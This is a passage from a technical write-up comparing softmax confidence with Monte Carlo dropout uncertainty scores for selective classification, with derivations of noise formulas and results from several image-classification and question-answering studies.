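With more than two classes, the top probability depends on several gaps between logits, and each gap has its own noise. The most detailed approximation from Lu and colleagues is

$$\bar p_k \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq k} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{z_k - z_i}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s_{ki}^2/8}}\right)},$$

where $s_{ki}$ is the standard deviation of the gap between logits $k$ and $i$. They rescale the results so that they sum to one.

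They also offer two simpler versions, one of which ignores the noise in the competing logits. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) separates that simplification from the other approximations in the derivation. Ignoring that noise is a poor fit for dropout, where the same mask affects every logit. Dropping a feature that adds equally to all the logits changes each logit but not the gaps between them. The detailed version accounts for this because it uses the noise in the gaps.

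If every gap has the same noise, the formula reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) proves that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 never lowers the predicted class's probability. Dividing the logits by a $\tau$ above 1 therefore never raises that probability.

With three or more classes, a common $\tau$ can still reorder inputs, as any temperature can, so equal noise preserves the ranking only approximately. In the earlier four-class example, images B and C swap places once $s$ reaches about 2.8, where $\tau$ is about 2.

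### Variance and mutual information

Top-class variance and mutual information measure disagreement between passes, so they match softmax response for a different reason. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at a margin of zero and flattens as the margin grows, so the same noise in the margin changes a confident prediction less than an undecided one.

Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the softmax response. The slope of $\sigma$ at $m$ is $p(1-p)$, so for small noise

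$$\text{standard deviation} \approx p(1-p)\,s.$$

Dividing the square of this by $2p(1-p)$, as in the earlier two-class formula that links variance to mutual information, gives

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2.$$

For a fixed $s$, both decrease as $p$ rises above one half. (A top probability below one half is possible only with three or more classes, and there the variance increases with $p$ instead.) With $s = 0.5$ for every input, the formulas give these values:

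| Softmax response | MC-mean response | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | .548 | .124 | .031 |
| .70 | .692 | .105 | .026 |
| .90 | .891 | .045 | .011 |
| .99 | .988 | .005 | .001 |

All four scores rank the inputs in the same order. In this case, the variance adds no information because it is a function of the softmax response.

Smith and Gal's approximation, the plain sum of the class variances, becomes $2p^2(1-p)^2s^2$ here. It agrees with the mutual information formula at $p = .5$ but is about 4% as large at $p = .99$. For a fixed $s$, it still gives the same ranking.

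Part of this relationship holds for noise of any size, because a confident average limits how much the passes can disagree. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, and Baldi and Sadowski note that the variance cannot exceed $E(1-E)$, where $E$ is the averaged probability. If the averaged probability of the top class is .99 in a two-class problem, the standard deviation is therefore at most .099 and the mutual information at most .056.

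The approximate formulas become inaccurate when the noise is large. For input A, with a margin of 3 and an $s$ of 2.5, the formula gives a standard deviation of .113, but the true value is .238 because some passes reach the steep part of the curve. The ranking can still be correct, though. If the noise is normal and $s$ is the same for every input, the variance always decreases as the margin moves away from zero, however large $s$ is.

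### How the noise depends on the features

The agreement is therefore close if $s$ is roughly constant, but there is no general reason for it to be. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) shows that each rescaled mask entry has a mean of 1 and a variance of $r/(1-r)$. The masks are independent, so the variance of the margin is

$$s^2 = \frac{r}{1-r} \sum_i c_i^2.$$

The margin adds up the contributions, while the noise adds up their squares. Two inputs can therefore have the same margin but different noise. The table shows three ways to reach a margin of 3 with a dropout rate of one half:

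| Contributions | Softmax response | $s$ | MC-mean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 features at +0.1 | .953 | 0.55 | .945 |
| 60 features at +0.1, 30 at −0.1 | .953 | 0.95 | .929 |
| 1 feature at +3 | .953 | 3.00 | .804 |

Softmax response gives all three the same score. The MC-mean response is lower when features conflict or when the prediction depends on a single feature. Dropout can thus distinguish inputs that softmax response cannot, but those distinctions may not help find errors. The normal approximation fails in the last row because a single feature has only two possible states. The exact average there is .749.

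The ordinary pass provides $s$ and all the contributions $c_i$, so when dropout affects only the last layer, a program can approximate the MC-mean response, the variance and the mutual information without repeated passes. *Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) similarly uses a normal approximation to avoid sampling masks during training.

#### Evidence that noise rises with the margin

Doubling every feature doubles every contribution, so it also doubles $s$ and, apart from the bias, $m$. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) write each logit as the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. The feature vector's length therefore acts like an inverse temperature. In the trained networks they examined, biases tended to be small and the weight vectors had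 similar lengths, so differences in confidence between inputs came largely from the length and direction of the feature vector.

Training encourages long feature vectors. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) shows that, for a correctly classified example, lengthening the features without changing their direction always lowers the softmax loss. *FedLAS* (2026), a method for calibrating networks, uses the size of the feature vector as a measure of confidence.

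*Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) gives an example in which the scale of the input changes but its content does not. Multiplying the pixel values of one ImageNet photograph by 0.7, 1 and 1.3 gave top probabilities from VGG-16 of .879, .925 and .969, respectively. For this single image, the log-odds (about 2.0, 2.5 and 3.4) rise roughly in line with the scale.

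#### What happens if the noise is proportional to the margin

If 100 features contribute equally and the dropout rate is one half, then $s = m/10$. The formulas now give:

| Softmax response | Margin | MC-mean response | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | 0.20 | .550 | .005 | .00005 |
| .70 | 0.85 | .700 | .018 | .00075 |
| .82 | 1.54 | .823 | .022 | .00173 |
| .90 | 2.20 | .898 | .020 | .00217 |
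| .99 | 4.60 | .988 | .005 | .00105 |

The MC-mean response still ranks the inputs in the same order as softmax response. Dividing $m$ by $\tau$ reduces large margins more than small ones but never changes their order, provided $s$ grows no faster than in proportion to $m$.

The disagreement scores do not preserve this ranking. The standard deviation is now proportional to $m\,p(1-p)$, which is largest at a margin of about 1.54, where $p$ is about .82. Ranking predictions from lowest to highest standard deviation matches the softmax ranking above that margin and reverses it below. A prediction at .55 has about the same standard deviation as one at .99, so this ranking would treat them as about equally confident.

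For mutual information, the turning point is even higher, at a margin of about 2.40 and a probability of about .92. Mutual information ranks the prediction at .55 as the most confident of the five, and the one at .70 as more confident than the one at .99.

Strict proportionality is as much a simplification as constant noise. It describes inputs whose features point in the same direction but differ in size. A faint image with few active features may have a small margin and little noise, but an ambiguous image may have a small margin because its strong features support different classes. If 30 features contribute +0.1 and another 30 contribute −0.1, the margin is zero but $s$ is 0.77 at a dropout rate of one half. The image's variance is then high, and MC dropout correctly rates it as uncertain.

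The close match on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is some indirect evidence, because Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked by variance, and proportional noise would damage that ranking. Either the noise stayed substantial on most undecided images, or too few images had probabilities in the reversed range to affect the curves. Plotting $s$ against $m$ for the test images would show which explanation is right, using only the last layer's weights and the features from one pass per image.

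Pearce and colleagues found that feature vectors tend to be shorter for images unlike the training data. Such images could have both small margins and little dropout noise, which would make variance an unreliable warning.

#### Training also limits the noise

A network trained with dropout has an incentive to keep $s$ small. Averaged over masks, the cross-entropy loss for an example is approximately

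$$\text{ordinary loss} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2.$$

The extra term equals the approximation to mutual information, so training with dropout directly penalises disagreement between passes on the training data. Baldi and Sadowski derive a closely related result from the gradient and conclude that dropout training tends to minimise the variance of each unit. They argue this is why the averaged probability stays close to the ordinary output in practice, even though very large noise would pull it to one half.

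The penalty is strongest when $p$ is near one half and almost disappears when $p$ is near 1. It therefore does little to reduce noise on confident inputs, which is another reason to expect $s$ to rise with $m$. If someone adds a dropout layer only after training, then training never penalized the noise, and there is less reason to expect a close match.

*RBUE* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the main weakness of MC dropout is that its passes are too highly correlated to give diverse predictions, and proposes randomising the activation functions instead. In the formulas here, similar passes mean a small $s$ and a $\tau$ close to 1, so this lack of diversity would also make the MC-mean response resemble softmax response.

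### Dropout in deeper layers

When dropout also acts before earlier layers, the ordinary pass is no longer exactly the geometric mean of the masked predictions, because the noise passes through nonlinear activation functions. The average output of a nonlinear function differs from its output at the average input.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its average output over dropout passes differs substantially from its output on the ordinary pass only when its mean input is near zero, where the unit switches on. Suppose its input under dropout is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean input is 0, the unit outputs 0 on the ordinary pass but averages about 0.40 over dropout passes. If the mean input is 2, the outputs are 2 and about 2.01.

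These differences change the average margin. If $b$ is the total change for an input, the two-class formula becomes

$$\text{MC-mean response} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m + b}{\tau}\right).$$

Deeper dropout can change the ranking even if $s$ is constant, because $b$ can vary between inputs. Two inputs with margins of 3 and 2.9 swap ranks if their values of $b$ differ by more than 0.1 in the right direction.

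Baldi and Sadowski argue that such shifts partly cancel because each layer adds up many small errors with positive and negative weights. They tested this on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, estimating the averages from 10,000 masks per input. The gap between a unit's average output and its output on the ordinary pass grew very slowly with depth, and only among active units. The spread across masks did not noticeably increase in the upper layers. These results support the idea that $b$ is usually small, but they measured individual units, not the margins that determine the ranking.

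The noise may also stop being normally distributed. With dropout just before the last layer, each mask entry affects the margin independently. With dropout in earlier layers, one missing unit changes many later features together, so $s^2$ is no longer a simple sum of squares. *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) proves that the noise becomes normal in very wide networks with random weights. The paper also tests a trained network with seven hidden layers of 1,000 units, using photographs of clothing and 30,000 dropout passes per image. In the last hidden layer, only about 40% of the units had normally distributed inputs, while another 40% had skewed inputs and 20% had inputs with heavier, exponential tails.

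Shuffling the trained weights made the distributions close to normal again, so the departure from normal came from the structure training had given the weights, not from their sizes. The tails were also heavier for test images than for training images, and heavier still for images made by overlaying two training images. The normal approximation may therefore be least accurate on unusual inputs.

Skewed noise can affect the score even when $m$ and $s$ stay the same. Both distributions in this table have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2:

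| Margin on 80% of passes | Margin on 20% of passes | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | .839 |
| 2 | 7 | .904 |

Normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation gives about .87. The first input has a lower average because one pass in five predicts the other class. The second input's unusual passes only make an already likely class more likely.

*On Fast Dropout and its Applicability to Recurrent Networks* (2013) describes a way to estimate the effect of deeper dropout without sampling, by calculating the mean and variance of each unit layer by layer. The method keeps only those two numbers, so it would give both inputs in the table the same score, while repeated passes would give them different scores. With deeper dropout, repeated passes can therefore provide information that the ordinary pass and a simple noise formula do not.

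## Whether repeated passes add information about errors

Dropout passes use the same input and weights as the ordinary pass, and the random masks are unrelated to the correct label. MC dropout can therefore add information about errors beyond the ordinary logits only if the noise affects inputs with the same logits differently and that difference is associated with being wrong. The first condition can hold, since inputs with the same margin can have very different amounts of dropout noise, but the second has to be tested empirically.

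Suppose a network gives 200 images identical logits, and therefore identical softmax response scores, and misclassifies ten of them. Across dropout passes, its outputs vary little for half the images and a lot for the other half. If each half contains five errors, the variation doesn't help detect them, and its error-detection AUROC is 0.50. If the high-variation half contains nine of the ten errors, rejecting that half removes those nine, and the AUROC is 0.71.

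### The redundancy condition

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, turn this idea into a theorem for a different kind of noise, applied to the image instead of the network. Each image gets six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint random noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of $S$ and $1 - D$, where $S$ is label stability, the share of altered copies that keep the predicted class, and $D$ is the average change in the largest probability.

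Let $z$ be the ordinary logits, $\Delta_k$ the change in the logits that alteration $k$ causes, and $Z$ equal to 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The redundancy condition is

$$(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K) \perp Z \mid z,$$

which means that, among inputs with the same logits, the changes are statistically independent of whether the prediction is right. If the condition holds, no score computed from $z$, $S$ and $D$ can have a higher error-detection AUROC than $\Pr(Z = 1 \mid z)$, the chance of being right given the ordinary logits. The proof has three steps:

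1. $S$ and $D$ depend only on $z$ and the changes $\Delta_k$, so under the condition they too are independent of $Z$ once $z$ is known.
2. It follows that $\Pr(Z = 1 \mid z, S, D) = \Pr(Z = 1 \mid z)$.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about optimal tests, ranking inputs by their chance of being right gives the highest AUROC that the available information allows. That ranking is the same with or without $S$ and $D$.

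The theorem compares the extra measurements with the best possible function of the logits, and softmax response is only one such function. Even when the theorem's condition holds, extra passes could beat softmax response by weighting the gaps between logits better, but in principle a better function of the ordinary logits could do the same.

Kalita and Singh also prove that an alteration can change the predicted class only if the logit margin $m$ satisfies

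$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta_k \rVert.$$

For another class to overtake the top class, its logit must gain at least the margin $m$ on the top logit. This gain is at most the sum of the absolute changes in the two logits, which is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the full logit vector. For example, if the top logit falls by 1, the other class's logit rises by 1 and the rest stay fixed, the length is $\sqrt{2}$ and the change can overturn a margin of up to 2. Label stability therefore depends partly on the margin, which the ordinary logits already provide.

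### Tests with altered images

The table compares the error-detection AUROC of the two scores on clean images. "Frozen" networks keep features learned on ImageNet, and only their last layer is trained on the new task.

| Networks | Softmax response | Consistency score | Where consistency was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | .876 | .819 | none of 16 configurations |
| Frozen transformers | .891 | .855 | 6 of 36 runs |
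| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | .920 | .904 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Mixed collection of 13 frozen networks | .865 | .778 | none of 39 runs |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score needs seven passes per image and took 8 to 15 times as long.

A score that performs worse in such a comparison can still add information, so the table does not show that the consistency measures are redundant. Two further tests are more direct. Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicts correctness from softmax response and the margin, then added the consistency measures. Adding label stability changed the AUROC by +0.001, and adding both measures changed it by −0.001.

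They also held the margin nearly fixed by sorting the images in each of 84 runs with frozen networks into ten groups by margin. They then checked whether the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515, barely above chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. This is close to the useless case in the example of 200 images.

The fixed-margin test left out groups with fewer than five errors, so we can probably learn little from it about the most confident predictions. A separate comparison covers predictions with a softmax response of at least .90, about 600 images and 15 errors per run. For these, label stability was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, while the full consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773.

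Averaging worked better than measuring agreement. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for softmax response. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement is only another, noisier estimate of the same quantity.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Under the redundancy condition, some function of the ordinary logits would do at least as well as the average. So either softmax response was not the best function of the logits, or the flipped and shifted copies contained new information about errors. The fixed-margin test cannot be used to tell which, because it used the six original alterations and other networks. Averaging also gave no gain in the mixed collection, where both it and softmax response scored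 0.865.

### From altered images to dropout masks

The theorem applies to dropout with hardly any change. Let $\Delta_t$ be the logits on dropout pass $t$ minus the ordinary logits $z$. The MC-mean response, top-class variance and mutual information depend only on $z$ and these differences, so the same proof covers them.

The experimental results do not transfer as easily to MC dropout. Kalita and Singh trained some networks with dropout left on, but only to see whether consistency scores would expose an abnormal model. They did not test whether dropout noise predicts errors, so extending their negative result to MC dropout is an inference, and there are reasons both to doubt and to believe it.

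In one comparison, they trained five last layers on the same frozen features and averaged the outputs, which gave an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for one last layer. This resembles dropout before the last layer, because in both cases all the variation comes from how the network uses a fixed set of features. Cattelan and Silva's results also fit the inference, since the MC-mean response ranked predictions at least as well as variance or mutual information.

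On the other hand, dropout might reveal fragility that a mild change to the image misses. If a prediction depends on one strong feature, a two-degree rotation probably leaves that feature in place, while a dropout mask can remove it. The redundancy condition concerns whether such predictions are wrong more often than others with the same logits, and the experiments with altered images do not establish whether they are.

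### Noisy and manipulated images

The condition is most likely to fail when something has distorted the ordinary logits. Kalita and Singh found two such cases.

The first was random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. On four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. A score based on the blurred copy alone did even better, reaching 0.878 compared with the margin's 0.753. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Two noisy images can therefore have the same logits but respond differently to the blur.

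A system needs suitable training examples to benefit from the consistency measures. Adding them to a model based on confidence raised its AUROC by 0.13 when the model had trained on labelled images with the same noise, by 0.067 when it had trained on other corruptions that included other kinds of noise, and by only 0.009 when it had trained on clean images.

The second case was images manipulated to mislead the classifier. At the weakest level of manipulation, the consistency score distinguished them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax response scored 0.37. A value below 0.5 means the manipulated images usually received higher confidence than the clean ones. The consistency score also ranked errors better in a mixture of clean and manipulated images, at 0.87 compared with 0.32. However, the consistency score is not a dependable defence, because an adversary who knows about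 the check can evade it.

Nothing in dropout corresponds directly to the blur, because switching off units does not remove noise from the image. Smith and Gal's work suggests that disagreement between dropout passes can also help detect manipulated images, but the mechanism would have to be different.

### Correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty

A common argument for repeated passes is that they separate aleatoric uncertainty, estimated by expected entropy, from epistemic uncertainty, estimated by mutual information. A single ordinary pass gives an entropy but no measure of disagreement between passes, so mutual information seems to require repeated passes.

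In practice, the two estimates rank images in similar orders. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports rank correlations of 0.78 or more on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.93 or more for eleven of twelve methods, including MC dropout. The exception was an ensemble of several output layers on one shared network.

Highly correlated estimates can still rank some images differently. If the estimates are related as jointly normal variables are, a rank correlation of 0.78 means that they order about 79% of image pairs the same way, and 0.93 means about 89%. Under the noise formulas for dropout, the correlation should be strong when all inputs have similar noise, because mutual information then depends mostly on the softmax response.

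Part of the correlation is inevitable, because a blurred or half-hidden object is ambiguous to people and also likely to be unusual for the network. To estimate this part, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric estimate with the disagreement among human annotators. Its rank correlation with the epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, well below the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The inevitable part may be larger than these figures suggest, because annotators agree completely on many images, which creates ties, and a small number of annotators gives a noisy measure of ambiguity. Both can lower the measured correlation.

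A test that varies the amount of training data shows the mixing more directly. The table gives the average MC dropout estimates on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Share of training data | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .209 | .103 |
| 50% | .104 | .046 |
| 100% | .055 | .037 |

The test images are equally ambiguous in every row, so a pure measure of ambiguity would stay constant. Expected entropy fell by 74%, more than the 64% fall in mutual information, so this supposedly aleatoric estimate also reflects how much the model has learned. The entropy of an ordinary pass is similar to expected entropy, so an ordinary pass may already contain some of the information that repeated passes are meant to add.

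#### How well dropout predicted correctness

Most methods in the benchmark were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network at predicting correctness on ImageNet. In an earlier version of the study, MC dropout ranked first of eleven methods on this task and was the only one consistently better than the ordinary network. This is evidence that repeated passes add at least some information about errors, but the advantage was small, since all but one of the methods scored within 0.023 of each other.

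Mucsányi and colleagues also made three choices that could each have given dropout a small gain. They trained the dropout network separately, took its predicted class from the averaged output, and used the best of eight methods for turning the passes into a score. MC dropout took 2.12 seconds per batch of images, about 35 times as long as the ordinary network's 0.061 seconds.

### Why softmax response reacts to unfamiliar inputs

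Softmax confidence can separate familiar images from unrelated ones. According to Pearce and colleagues, studies of this task report AUROC values between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence, and methods designed for the task typically add only one to five points. They attribute softmax's performance to two tendencies of trained networks. These results contradict the common criticism that softmax response captures only ambiguity and misses gaps in what a model has learned, because such a score could not separate the two kinds of images.

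One reason softmax confidence can flag unfamiliar inputs is the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector, and training spreads these vectors out almost evenly, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes where an unfamiliar input can fall. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of handwritten digit, fixing the last layer in various arrangements. All the networks classified digits with about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with the even arrangement or an ordinary trainable layer were good at recognising pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

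The other tendency is that a deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, or contains them in unusual combinations. With an even arrangement of $K$ classes and weight vectors of length one, softmax response is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]},$$

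where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the feature vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the nearest class vector. The length measures how strongly the features are present, and the cosine measures how familiar their combination is. With ten classes, a length of 6 and a cosine of .9 give a score of .98. Halving the length reduces the score to .70, and so does reducing the cosine to .4.

Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the filtering by generating over 100 million random black-and-white patterns, each nine by nine pixels, and passing them through a digit classifier. The patterns with the highest confidence contained recognisable traces of digits.

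For networks trained on five standard image datasets, the entropy of the softmax output separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of a perfect score. The researchers attribute 4.2 of those points mainly to unfamiliar images that fell in high-confidence regions, and the other 7.4 to feature overlap, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same features in the last layer.

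Feature overlap also limits MC dropout. If two images have the same last-layer features, dropout applied to those features gives both images the same distribution of outputs, however many passes the system runs. Dropout in earlier layers could still separate them. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying whether MC dropout strengthens the two existing tendencies, instead of assuming that it adds a new ability. Their tests used unrelated image datasets with little ambiguity, so softmax response may do worse on subtler kinds of unfamiliar input.

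### The case for a separate measure of model uncertainty

The opposing argument is that model uncertainty matters because it affects what should happen after the system abstains. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A person may be able to name an object that is clearly visible in a photograph but that the network has never seen. If the object is hidden, asking a person does not help, and it is better to take another photograph.

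Two photographs could each have a softmax response of .50, and the network could be equally likely to misclassify them. A measure of model uncertainty would then not help rank them by risk of error, but it could still help decide which one to send to a person and which one to retake. A risk-coverage curve does not measure this benefit because it ignores what happens to rejected inputs.

De Jong and colleagues also object to treating correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates as evidence that the separation has failed. If ambiguous images tend to be ones the model knows little about, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties will be correlated. They argue that a test should change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. More training data should reduce the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. Randomly swapping training labels should raise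 the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one roughly unchanged.

De Jong and colleagues ran these tests on several methods, including MC dropout with 50 passes. On CIFAR-10, mutual information behaved much as the theory requires, falling as the training set grew and staying fairly steady as label noise increased. Expected entropy did not, because it rose with more training data, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues had seen it fall. The conflict may be due to differences in training, as de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller sets. Whether it rises or falls with more data, expected entropy does not measure ambiguity alone.

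Fine-tuning may make epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty even harder to separate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and true aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch.

The mutual information results support the opposing case, but they are averages over whole test sets from separately trained models. A selective classifier needs an estimate that distinguishes individual inputs. Mutual information could fall on average with more training data and still rank the images within one model much as softmax response does.

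One could test MC dropout directly by keeping one network's ordinary predictions fixed, grouping the images by their ordinary logits, and checking whether variance or mutual information separates right from wrong predictions within each group. A within-group AUROC well above 0.5 would show that the repeated passes add information about errors.

Testing whether repeated passes help with deferral would also require answers from people. If the passes help, then among images with the same softmax response, people should correct a larger share of the network's errors when mutual information is high. This result would justify the extra passes even if the risk-coverage curve stayed the same.

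## Where the two scores give different results

Geifman and El-Yaniv found that softmax response worked much better than Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet. They applied both scores to the predictions of one VGG-16 network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with the negative top-class variance from dropout. Softmax response was also clearly better when they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five most probable.

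The system answered 600 of every 1,000 images, making about 60 errors with softmax response and more than 120 with dropout. The other reported figures imply that the network misclassified between 22% and 31% of all the images. Softmax response therefore rejected at least 73% of the errors, and dropout at most about 61%. Rejecting images at random would have removed 40%.

The two scores gave nearly identical curves on CIFAR-100, even though the CIFAR-100 network was no more accurate than the ImageNet network. It had an error rate of 24% at 88% coverage, and the ImageNet network had the same error rate at 91% coverage. Low accuracy therefore cannot explain the gap between the scores on ImageNet.

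### Top-class variance with many classes

The number of classes may partly explain the difference, though this is inferred from the noise formulas and Geifman and El-Yaniv did not test it. With two classes, the top probability $p$ is never below one half, so its standard deviation across passes, about $p(1-p)s$, falls as $p$ rises. With 1,000 classes, $p$ can be far below one half, where $p(1-p)$ is also small.

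Suppose that all the other classes have the same logit, which is $g$ below the top one. With $K$ classes, the softmax response is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-g}} = \sigma\big(g - \ln(K-1)\big).$$

This is the two-class curve shifted to the right by $\ln(K-1)$, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. If dropout changes the gap $g$ with standard deviation $s$, the formula $p(1-p)s$ still holds for small noise:

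| Gap $g$ | Top probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | .05 | .0475$s$ |
| 5.52 | .20 | .16$s$ |
| 6.91 | .50 | .25$s$ |
| 8.29 | .80 | .16$s$ |
| 9.85 | .95 | .0475$s$ |

Ranking by variance gives a prediction with probability .05 the same confidence as one with probability .95, and more confidence than one with probability .80. If these probabilities are roughly accurate, the system would accept predictions that are wrong 95% of the time before predictions that are wrong 20% of the time.

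The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 also has enough classes for a top probability as low as .05, and variance worked well there. The ImageNet network would also need to have produced many more low top probabilities than the CIFAR-100 network. That is plausible, because a network can fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 much more closely than the 1.2 million of ImageNet, and a close fit pushes the top probabilities towards 1.

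Ranking the same dropout passes by the MC-mean response would test the argument. The averages for the predictions at .05 and .95 stay far apart under moderate noise, so most of the ImageNet gap should disappear. Mutual information should also avoid the problem if the noise affects each logit separately, because it includes the fluctuations of all the other classes. If each logit has independent noise with standard deviation $u$, then

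$$\text{mutual information} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}u^2\Big(1 - \sum_j p_j^2\Big),$$

which is about $.50u^2$ for the prediction at .05 and $.05u^2$ for the one at .95.

Noise that grows with the gap is another possible cause, and plotting $s$ against $g$ for the ImageNet images would test it.

### The same pattern in question answering

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared two dropout scores on a task with many possible answers. The system, built on the language model BERT, answers a question by selecting a run of words from a passage. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 such runs.

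They trained the system on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia questions. Both scores were applied to the same answers from the ordinary pass, so the results differ only in how the answers are ranked. The dropout scores used 30 passes. The table gives the average results, with the area under the risk-coverage curve in percent.

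| Score | Area (lower is better) | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Mean probability of the answer over dropout passes | 18.4 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Negative variance of that probability | 28.1 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The system was wrong on about 40% of the questions, so a random ranking would have an area of about 40. Variance was better than a random ranking but much worse than softmax response, while the mean of the same passes was better than softmax response. This is the result expected from the many-class argument, but Kamath and colleagues did not examine whether low top probabilities caused it.

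Softmax response worked poorly on the mixture because the same score corresponded to different accuracies in the two halves. At a score of .6, about 80% of the answers were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues also trained a small model to predict whether an answer was right. It used the passage length, the answer length and the five largest softmax probabilities from one pass. Its area was 18.5, almost the same as the dropout mean's, and it covered 56.1% of the questions at 80% accuracy. It needed 3,200 labelled examples for training, half of them from a dataset that was not in the test mixture.

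Replacing the softmax probabilities with dropout averages and adding the variance as a feature reduced the area to 17.3 and raised coverage to 60.0%. This is some evidence that repeated passes add information about errors, but a better model using all the ordinary outputs might have achieved the same gain.

### Image classifiers under distribution shift

Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on images. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on each of six datasets, then tested them on images from the same source and on several kinds of shifted data. For MC dropout, they averaged 50 passes to get both the prediction and the confidence score. They computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding did not put softmax response at a disadvantage.

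The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better. "Softmax" is softmax response and "dropout" is the MC-mean response.

| Test data | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, dropout | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same source as training** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.02 | 3.70 |
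| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 86.1 | 113 |
| **Shifted data** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.0 | 81.4 | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 | 217 | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 175 | 173 | 105 | 108 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 62.5 | 304 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 145 |

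The corrupted images have 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Unseen subclasses are new varieties of a familiar category, such as a dog breed missing from the training data.

On data from the same source, dropout had a lower AURC than softmax response in 11 of the 12 comparisons, usually by a small amount. Under shift, dropout was better in four of the five convolutional comparisons and worse in all five transformer comparisons. The largest difference was on tissue slides from a new hospital, where the transformer's AURC was almost five times as high with dropout.

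#### How much of the difference comes from accuracy

Jaeger and colleagues also report accuracy and error-detection AUROC separately. This table gives both in percent.

| Network and shift | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, dropout | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CAMELYON | 83.4 | 60.5 | 78.6 | 64.4 |
| Transformer, iWildCam | 74.0 | 59.7 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 corruptions | 93.2 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
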